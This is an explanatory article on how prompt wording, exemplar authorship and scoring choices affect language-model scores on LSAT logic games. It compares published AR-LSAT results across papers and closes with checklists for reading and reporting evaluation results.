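Running every prompt on every question is practical for 20 prompts, but not always for hundreds. Sclar and colleagues developed FormatSpread to find the range with less computation. They first wrote a grammar that generates equivalent formats by changing details such as capital letters, spaces, separators and option labels. For example, one format might begin a field with "Passage:" and another with "PASSAGE :". The exemplars and their order stay the same.

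The program then searches for the best and worst formats with Thompson sampling, a method for dividing a limited number of trials among options of unknown quality:

1. For each format, the program keeps a probability distribution over its possible accuracy. After $S$ correct answers in $N$ trials, this is a Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha + S$ and $\beta + N - S$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the initial guess.
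2. It draws one random value from each distribution and picks the format with the highest value.
3. It tests that format on a small batch of new questions, such as 20, and updates its distribution.
4. After spending half of the budget this way, it uses the other half to look for the worst format, picking the lowest value each time.

A format with poor early results rarely gets another batch in the first half, so most batches go to more promising formats. With 320 formats and 51,200 responses, the program's estimate came within 1 point of the true range on average, compared with 4 points when the responses were divided equally among the formats.

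On 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, the median range was 7.5 points with ten formats per task. With 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median range of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56, at an average cost of under $10 per task. Part of the spread for the open models may come from the scoring, because Sclar's team mostly compared the probabilities of the possible answers, a method Hua's team later criticized. For GPT-3.5, the program scored the text of the answers instead. This avoids the problem, but the program could still have marked some correct answers wrong because of their format.

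The researchers also tested whether small edits to a prompt's format change accuracy in a consistent direction. Across three formats, each one edit away from the last, accuracy rose or fell steadily in about 33% of cases, which is what random ordering would produce. Someone trying to improve a prompt through small formatting changes is therefore mostly guessing.

FormatSpread finds the extremes, but many evaluators also want to know how a model would score with a typical prompt. Mizrahi and others proposed reporting summary figures over many prompts, such as the average score. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) build on this proposal in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*. Their method, PromptEval, estimates the whole distribution of scores from a small fraction of the possible responses.

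It borrows a model from educational testing, in which students of different ability answer questions of different difficulty. Here the prompts take the place of the students. The probability that prompt $i$ leads to a correct answer on question $j$ is

$$P(y_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the quality of the prompt and $\beta_j$ the difficulty of the question. A prompt with $\theta = 0.5$ has a 62% chance on a question with $\beta = 0$ and a 38% chance on one with $\beta = 1$.

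The program spreads its trials about evenly across both prompts and questions. It fits $\theta$ and $\beta$ to the results and uses them to predict the missing answers. A prompt's estimated score combines its observed answers with the predicted ones. Versions that also use information about the prompts' wording were generally more accurate.

PromptEval accurately estimated the distribution of MMLU scores over 100 prompts using about as many responses as two single-prompt evaluations. MMLU's 57 subjects average about 250 questions each, close to the 230 in AR-LSAT. Two evaluations' worth of responses on AR-LSAT would be 460, compared with 23,000 for running all 100 prompts on every question. The median score is the easiest to estimate, and the scores of the best and worst prompts need more trials.

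The statistical model has no interaction between prompt and question, so a better prompt has to be better on every question. This may not suit logic games, where one author's plan could help with sequence games and hurt with grouping games. Fitting each type of game separately would reduce the problem but leave fewer questions for each estimate.

Maia Polo and colleagues also found that the best and worst prompts typically differed by about 10 points on a single MMLU subject but by much less on the average over all subjects. Different prompts did well in different subjects, and most of these differences cancelled out. An average over several types of logic game could hide an author effect in the same way, so the scores for each type are worth reporting too.

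Neither method solves the main practical difficulty, that somebody has to write the exemplars. A program can produce 320 formats in seconds, but it can't produce rationales written by 320 different people. An evaluator who has 20 hand-written prompts can run them all without searching. The search methods become useful if each prompt also comes in many orders and formats, or if a model writes the rationales.

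### Average, best and worst

The average score across exemplar authors is usually the best main result, because it estimates what a model would score with another competent author's exemplars. It also removes the incentive to keep searching for a prompt that happens to score well. *TREAT* (2025), a set of programming tests, reports averages over several prompts for this reason, although most models kept the same rank with every prompt. A single prompt can therefore be adequate for ranking models even when the choice of prompt changes their scores.

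Unlike the average, the best prompt's score measures what the model can do when somebody has worked to find a good prompt. Only one of three people could get a model to solve the list-reversal task, so an average would have made the model look mostly incapable. The best score should be measured on questions that were not used to choose the prompt, and the report should state how many prompts the author tried.

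The score from the worst prompt shows the risk of relying on one author. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest using the 5th percentile of scores to estimate what an inexperienced user might get, and the 95th to estimate what an expert might achieve. Percentiles depend less than the extremes on how many prompts someone tried, but with only five authors, a researcher has little choice but to report the lowest and highest scores.

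Maximum and minimum performance are not always the two ends of one range. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a set of tests in Italian, defines maximum performance as a model's score with its best prompt, but minimum performance as the lowest score that any model gets with a given prompt.

One problem with averaging scores across prompts is that the result depends on which prompts are in the pool. Adding prompts from five careless authors would lower the average, but we would learn little about the model. Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question how to choose the prompts. For exemplars, a reasonable approach is to decide on the exemplar authors and their instructions in advance, and to exclude a prompt only for a logical error or a broken answer format, never for a low score. Sclar and colleagues accept that one prompt is enough for someone building a product who only needs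 it to work well.

The report should also describe the decoding settings, because they can change how much the prompt affects the score. *Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) examines models that can fill in several words at once. On GSM8K, their accuracy varied much more between nearly identical prompts when they did this than when they filled in one word at a time.

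A complete result could then be short. Suppose that five authors' prompts average 52%, 56%, 58%, 61% and 63% on the 230 LSAT questions, each averaged over two exemplar sets and two orders. The evaluator could report a mean of 58%, a range of 52% to 63% between authors, and a 95% interval of 53% to 63% for the average over other authors, with the questions, sets and orders unchanged. An interval that also covered new questions would be wider.

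## Comparing reported scores across papers

Many published scores for language models on logic games come from the same 230 AR-LSAT test questions, but each team used its own prompt and often its own scoring rules, so the scores are less comparable than they look.

### Published scores for logic games

Three of the main sources test a solver method, in which the model only translates the game into logic. One is Ye and colleagues' SatLM. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) uses SatLM's notation for LSAT games and falls back on the model's chain-of-thought answer if the solver can't run a translation. *LOGIC-LM++* (Kirtania, Gupta and Radhakrishna, 2024) adds a step in which the model compares a corrected translation with the previous one and keeps the better one.

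The other sources test models without a solver. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022) covers dozens of models and a wide range of tasks. *STREET* (Ribeiro, Wang and colleagues, 2023) requires a proof with numbered premises as well as an answer. *AGIEval* (Zhong, Cui and colleagues, 2023) tests OpenAI models on admission and qualification exams. Wanjun Zhong also led the work on AR-LSAT. Malik's thesis uses a separate set of 413 questions.

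The last three columns give accuracy in percent. In greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable next word. A dash marks anything that doesn't apply or isn't known.

| Source | Model | Exemplars | Rationales by | Questions | Decoding | Answer only | Chain of thought | With solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | code-davinci-002 | 8 | team member | 230 | greedy | 22.0 | 23.5 | 35.0 |
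| Ye and colleagues | text-davinci-003 | 8 | team member | 230 | greedy | – | 21.7 | 30.4 |
| Ye and colleagues | gpt-3.5-turbo | 8 | team member | 230 | greedy | – | 23.9 | 30.0 |
| Pan and colleagues | text-davinci-003 | 2 | not stated | 230 or 231 | greedy | 22.5 | 22.5 | 25.5 |
| Pan and colleagues | gpt-3.5-turbo | 2 | not stated | 230 or 231 | greedy | 20.3 | 17.3 | 26.4 |
| Pan and colleagues | GPT-4 | 2 | not stated | 230 or 231 | greedy | 33.3 | 35.1 | 43.0 |
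| Kirtania and colleagues | gpt-3.5-turbo | – | – | 231 | – | copied | copied | 28.1 |
| Kirtania and colleagues | GPT-4 | – | – | 231 | – | copied | copied | 46.3 |
| HELM | many | 5 | – | AR-LSAT | – | near chance | – | – |
| Ribeiro and colleagues | text-davinci-002 | up to 5 | expert annotators | part of a 500-question sample | greedy | – | 19.0 | – |
| Zhong, Cui and colleagues | ChatGPT | 0 | – | 230 | greedy | 24.4 | 22.6 | – |
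| Zhong, Cui and colleagues | ChatGPT | 5 | ChatGPT | 230 | greedy | 25.7 | 25.2 | – |
| Zhong, Cui and colleagues | GPT-4 | 0 | – | 230 | greedy | 35.2 | 34.4 | – |
| Zhong, Cui and colleagues | GPT-4 | 5 | ChatGPT | 230 | greedy | 33.9 | 31.7 | – |
| Malik | GPT-3.5 | 0 | – | 413, rotated | greedy | 21.3 | 23.2 | – |
| Malik | GPT-4 | 0 | – | 413, rotated | greedy | – | 33.0 | – |
| Malik | GPT-4 | 1 | prep sites, adapted | 413, rotated | greedy | – | 28.3 | – |

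Even some of these labels need checking against the rest of the paper, because papers sometimes describe the same test inconsistently. Pan and colleagues give 231 test questions in their main text and 230 in an appendix. Their GPT-4 baselines correspond to 77 and 81 correct answers out of 231, but their solver score fits only 99 out of 230. Malik's thesis attributes GPT-4's 33% to prompting with several exemplars in the introduction, but to zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting in the results chapter.

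Scores for the whole LSAT are not comparable with scores for the logic games alone. With no exemplars and no request for reasoning, GPT-4 correctly answered 80.6% of the Logical Reasoning questions in AGIEval, 85.9% of the reading questions and 35.2% of the logic games questions. That comes to about 71% over all 1,000 LSAT questions, roughly twice its score on the games.

### Which rows can be compared

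Only a few pairs of rows differ in nothing but the model or the method.

| Comparison | What else differs |
|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues: solver against chain of thought, same model | Almost nothing, since both prompts use the same eight games |
| Pan and colleagues: GPT-4 against gpt-3.5-turbo | Nothing apparent |
| Zhong, Cui and colleagues: GPT-4 against ChatGPT, five exemplars | The interface: a conversation for GPT-4, plain text for ChatGPT |
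| Ye against Pan: solver, same model | Number and choice of exemplars, their author, and the fallback when the solver fails |
| Kirtania against Pan: solver, same model | Pan's score leaves out Logic-LM's own correction step |
| Ribeiro against any other | Questions, exemplars and the proof format |
| Malik against any other | Questions, rotation of the options and exemplars |

Without a solver, GPT-4's six AR-LSAT scores agree surprisingly well. They lie between 31.7% and 35.2%, and each has a standard error of about 3.1 points. Asking for reasoning hardly changed GPT-4's accuracy in either study, so the rationales may have had little room to affect the scores. The agreement therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 was insensitive to who wrote them.

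The exemplar-based chain-of-thought scores for gpt-3.5-turbo (the model behind ChatGPT at the time) vary more: 17.3%, 23.9% and 25.2%. All three are close to chance, but the size of Logic-LM's lead depends heavily on which one is used as the baseline. Its 26.4% is 9.1 points above Pan and colleagues' own baseline, 2.5 above Ye and colleagues' and only 1.2 above AGIEval's. With GPT-4, Logic-LM would still beat the best published score without a solver by almost 8 points.

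The GPT-4 gain is also more certain than it looks. If the two scores, 43.0% and 35.1%, are treated as coming from separate samples, they differ by only 1.8 standard errors. But the solver could run only 32.6% of GPT-4's translations, about 75 questions, and the fallback answered the rest. If the fallback gave the same answers as the baseline, as greedy decoding makes likely, the methods could differ only on those 75 questions. The solver got about 45 of them right and the baseline about 27. Even if as few questions as possible were answered correctly by both, the difference would still be significant at the 5% level in a paired test, but barely.

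More than half of Logic-LM's correct answers with GPT-4 came from ordinary chain of thought. Better-written rationales in the chain-of-thought exemplars would probably have raised both Logic-LM's score and the score for chain of thought alone.

Ribeiro and colleagues' 19.0% partly measures whether the model could finish a proof in an unfamiliar notation, because about a third of the incorrect outputs they checked, from this model and another, contained no answer. All their AR-LSAT scores are whole percentages, which suggests a test of about 100 questions and a standard error of about 4 points.

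When two papers used different authors, the uncertainty has to include the choice of prompt. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of scores across reasonable prompts, and each paper used one, then

$$SE_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}+2\sigma^2}$$

For two scores near 50% on separate sets of 230 questions, chance alone would explain a difference of up to about 9 points, or about 14 if $\sigma$ is 4 points. Using the same questions in both papers reduces the first two terms but not the third. Very few published differences between similar models would pass this test on AR-LSAT.

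### Copied baselines and mixed percentages

Kirtania and colleagues didn't rerun the baselines on AR-LSAT. Their answer-only, chain-of-thought and Logic-LM scores match Pan and colleagues' to two decimal places. Reusing published scores saves money and is common practice, but the new method then benefits from any improvement in the hosted model since the original test.

The copied Logic-LM score was also the wrong baseline, because it comes from a table that leaves out Logic-LM's correction step, in which the model sees the solver's error message and tries again. With that step, the solver could run 39.8% of GPT-4's translations, and 58.8% of those gave the right answer. If the fallback remained as accurate as it was without correction, Logic-LM's total would have been about 44.4% instead of 43.0%. LOGIC-LM++'s lead would then shrink from 3.3 points to about 2, or four or five questions.

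Another table, meant to isolate the effect of the new comparison step, has a similar fault. Its figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo without the step match those that Pan and colleagues published for a different model, text-davinci-003.

Reported percentage improvements can also mislead, because some are relative increases and others are differences in percentage points. Pan and colleagues report an improvement of 24.14% on AR-LSAT, which is the average relative increase over answer-only prompting; the average gain is 6.3 percentage points. The abstract of *LOGIC-LM++* gives average improvements of 18.5% over standard prompting, 12.3% over chain of thought and 5% over Logic-LM. The first two figures match the GPT-4 scores as differences in percentage points, but the third matches only as a relative increase. The gain over Logic-LM is 3.1 percentage points.

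A change in the number of attempts can be harder to notice. On the 43 in-and-out questions, Malik reports 70% for GPT-4 and 46% for GPT-3.5 after the models had reflected on their errors and tried again. If a model retries exactly the questions it got wrong, a guesser that doesn't repeat its first answer will score $0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.25 = 40\%$ on average. On that assumption, GPT-3.5's score is only 6 points above guessing, while GPT-4's is still well above it.

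### A gain that the baseline's author can't easily explain

SatLM's result on logic games holds up better than most. With code-davinci-002 and greedy decoding, the solver method scored 35.0% and chain of thought 23.5%. The standard error of the difference, treating the scores as separate samples, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.35 \times 0.65 + 0.235 \times 0.765}{230}} = 0.042$$

so the gap of 11.5 points is about 2.7 standard errors. The method also led by 8.7 points with text-davinci-003 and by 6.1 with gpt-3.5-turbo.

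The chain-of-thought prompts by three members of the team all stayed near 20%, which is evidence against blaming the baseline's score on a poor author. Under the solve-or-guess model, a score of 23.5% means that the language model solved about 4% of the questions and guessed the rest, and 35.0% means that it solved about 19%. Another author would have had to more than quadruple the share solved to close the gap, and nobody had come close to doing that with a model of that period.

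The evidence is weaker for the solver prompt, because Ye and colleagues describe no similar comparison of prompts written by different people. If someone else had translated the same eight games, the prompt might have scored less than 35.0%.

The scoring rule is a smaller uncertainty. On 230 questions, 80 correct answers would be 34.8% and 81 would be 35.2%, so a score of 35.0% can't come from simply counting correct answers. The researchers may have given partial credit when the solver returned no answer.

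They also compared the methods by taking the most common of five answers, and the solver method led by 37.4% to 23.1%. This comparison is slightly less fair than the greedy one. They sampled the solver's translations with more randomness than the baseline's reasoning because they had found that this worked better, but they don't mention testing other settings for the baseline.

### One exemplar out of eight

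In the same paper, the exemplars considerably changed the size of a gain. For the 547 problems in GSM-SYS, Ye and colleagues started with the eight exemplars that earlier researchers had used for arithmetic, but the baselines did poorly with them. They then replaced one randomly chosen exemplar with a problem from GSM-SYS and tested all three methods with both sets of exemplars.

| Method | Original exemplars (%) | One replaced (%) | Change (points) |
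|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 35.7 | 46.5 | +10.8 |
| Model writes a program | 36.1 | 43.4 | +7.3 |
| SatLM | 66.7 | 69.4 | +2.7 |
| SatLM's lead over chain of thought | 31.0 | 22.9 | −8.1 |

Replacing one exemplar gave chain-of-thought prompting about 59 more correct answers on GSM-SYS and cut SatLM's lead by more than a quarter. On the more general GSM8K test, the same replacement raised the chain-of-thought score by only 0.3 points. The new exemplar probably showed the model how to set up and solve simultaneous equations, which GSM-SYS problems require but GSM8K problems rarely do. SatLM gained less because its solver already solves the equations.

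Both comparisons support the claim that SatLM is better on these problems, but a reader who saw only the one with the original exemplars would have overestimated its advantage by 8 points. Ye and colleagues deserve credit for improving their competitors' prompt and publishing both sets of results, since the original exemplars would have made their method look stronger.

### Unequal effort

Researchers usually work harder on their own method than on the baseline. They write their method's prompt and revise it after looking at the mistakes, but often take the baseline's prompt from an earlier paper that used another model or another kind of problem. In SatLM, Ye and colleagues followed this pattern on most tasks, taking the baseline prompts from existing work where they could and writing the solver prompts by hand.

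If $t_{\text{new}}$ and $t_{\text{base}}$ are the points that tuning added to each prompt, then

$$\text{reported gain} = \text{true gain} + t_{\text{new}} - t_{\text{base}}$$

where the true gain is what two untuned prompts of similar quality would show. Picking the best of several drafts can therefore produce an apparent gain even when the method is no better.

Using the same exemplar puzzles for both methods, as Ye's and Pan's teams did, removes one source of unfairness but doesn't ensure that the rationales are equally good. Pan and colleagues print one of their two chain-of-thought exemplars for AR-LSAT, which is a game about tours of a company's divisions. One of the game's rules is that if Operations is toured on Thursday, Production is toured on Friday. The rationale begins with the claim that Thursday and Friday "already have tours planned". This seems to treat the conditional as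 a fact, because the rule would be pointless if Thursday's tour were already fixed.

The final answer is still correct, so checking only the answers wouldn't have caught the mistake. It isn't clear that the mistake lowered the scores, since gpt-3.5-turbo did 3 points worse with the rationales than without them, but GPT-4 did slightly better. Still, a baseline with an apparent logical error in one of its two exemplars isn't a strong test of what chain of thought can do.

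Paying experts doesn't guarantee good rationales either. Ribeiro and colleagues publish a rationale for a puzzle in which four boys and three girls use five lockers. A shared locker must have one boy and one girl, Juan must share, and Rachel can't. With seven children in five lockers, two lockers must be shared, so the other two girls, Nita and Trisha, must both share. The rationale omits this step. It lists Juan, Nita and Trisha as children who *can* share, cites a rule that only keeps Nita's and Trisha's lockers apart, and then states the right answer. The rationale comes from the development questions, so it may not have been in any prompt.

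In AGIEval, ChatGPT wrote the LSAT rationales after being given the correct answers. It solved only about a quarter of the logic games without them, so many of its explanations may be invalid arguments for a correct option. Zhong, Cui and colleagues released all the rationales, so others can check them.

Leaving out a baseline can also exaggerate a gain. Ye and colleagues didn't test zero-shot chain of thought, reasoning that it usually does much worse than exemplars. That had been true of earlier models on arithmetic, but on the logic games in AGIEval, text-davinci-003 scored 23.9% with zero-shot chain of thought and 22.6% with exemplars, and GPT-4 scored 34.4% and 31.7%. These differences could be due to chance, but they don't justify omitting the zero-shot baseline.

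### Moving a prompt to another model

Equal effort would be easier if a prompt tuned on one model worked as well on others. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *RCCM*, tested this with reasoning instructions, including Chain of Draft, which asks the model to write very short intermediate steps. They compared Chain of Draft with ordinary chain of thought on 120 mathematics problems, using Microsoft's small reasoning model Phi-4 Mini Reasoning and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

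| | Phi | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with chain of thought | 83 | 88 |
| Correct with Chain of Draft | 98 | 56 |
| Wrong answers that became right | 20 | 5 |
| Right answers that became wrong | 5 | 37 |

The same prompt change raised Phi's accuracy by 12.5 points and lowered Qwen's by 26.7, reversing their ranking. Two papers using different prompts could therefore both report accurate scores and still reach opposite conclusions about which model is better at mathematics.

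An instruction may not transfer from one model to another. In a related experiment, Phi and Qwen were asked for at most three short lines of reasoning. Phi produced more than 900 tokens. Qwen typically produced four or five, which is little more than an answer, so for Qwen the request in effect turned chain-of-thought prompting into standard prompting.

Phi's gain from that instruction depended on the length limit. Over three rounds of testing on 60 problems, the gain averaged 18.3 points with a limit of 2,048 tokens but only 6.7 with 4,096. Part of the benefit apparently came from finishing within the limit. The scoring program could also find a correct number in Phi's private reasoning when the response had no definite answer. When one of the researchers checked for a definite final answer in the first round, at the lower limit, the gain was between 3 and 10 points, too small to rule out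 chance.

These were instructions and mathematics problems, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about exemplars for logic games. But Xu's and Malik's results suggest that exemplars can also fail to transfer between models. If an evaluator tunes a prompt on one model and then uses it to compare several, that model will probably have an advantage.

### Ways to make scores comparable

One remedy is to give every model the same fixed prompt, as HELM does. This saves work because new models can be compared with old results. *StarCoder* (2023), for example, ranks a new model against others that already had HELM scores on most of the reasoning tasks, though some obvious competitors, including LLaMA, weren't yet in HELM. But a fixed prompt may suit some models better than others or measure the wrong thing. HELM's LSAT prompt gives five solved examples without rationales and has the model answer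 directly, so the near-chance scores don't show what the models could do with written reasoning.

Publishing the prompts takes the evaluator almost no effort and lets others find errors like the one about the tours. Publishing the models' outputs as well, as Zhong, Cui and colleagues did, lets others run paired tests later. But people also reuse convenient templates without much thought, on models and puzzles they weren't written for, and published exemplars can end up in the training data of later models.

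Ku's LSAT study is a good example of how to publish prompts. One appendix contains the full instruction for a step in which a model grades its own reasoning, including the required output format, and describes the accompanying message. Another gives accuracy for each of the three main prompts by test section, with a significance test for the differences. Readers who disagree with the wording can change it and rerun the test.

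A comparison of the most that models can do is fairer when each model uses its best prompt. In Zhang and Zhang's tests, Qwen led Phi by 73.3% to 69.2% with ordinary chain of thought, but Phi led by 81.7% to 73.3% when each used the best of nine strategies. This remedy also requires the most testing. Testing nine strategies on five models with 120 questions produced 5,400 recorded outcomes. Selecting each model's best score also inflates the results unless the evaluator measures the winning strategies again on new questions, and every model has to get the same number of attempts.

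Zero-shot prompting is the sensible default for current reasoning models, but someone still has to word the instruction, and "zero-shot chain of thought" can mean different procedures. In AGIEval's zero-shot setting, the model wrote an explanation and then answered in a separate step, while with exemplars it did both at once. Zero-shot scores are also hard to compare with those in older papers, and models that don't follow instructions well may lose points for their answer format.

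One short zero-shot prompt, used for all models and published in full, is probably the best compromise for comparing current models on logic games. If exemplars are necessary, for example to extend an older series of results, prompts by several authors are better than one inherited prompt. A method that uses a solver needs exemplars to teach the model the solver's notation, so it should be compared with both a zero-shot baseline and a baseline whose exemplars have carefully checked rationales.

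### Reading a claimed gain

- Are the model version, questions, decoding and length limit the same for both scores?
- Did the researchers run the baseline themselves, or copy its score? If they copied it, does it include all of the older method's steps?
- Who wrote the baseline's exemplars, and for which model? Did anyone try a second author or check the logic?
- How many versions of the new prompt did the team try, and on which questions?
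- Is the gain in percentage points or a relative increase? How many questions does it amount to?
- What happens when a method gives no answer? Is there a fallback, partial credit or a second attempt?
- Does the gain survive against the best score that anyone has published for the same model without the new method?

### Reporting a score

- The exact model version, the date of the test, and whether the prompt went in as a conversation or as plain text.
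- The full prompt, with the exemplars in order, where the puzzles came from, who wrote the rationales and who checked them.
- The number of prompts tried and the questions used to choose among them.
- The identifiers of the test questions and any corrections to the answer key.
- The decoding settings, the length limit and the number of runs.
- The scoring program and the share of responses with no readable answer.
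- The zero-shot score of the same model on the same questions.
- The result for each question, so that others can run paired tests.
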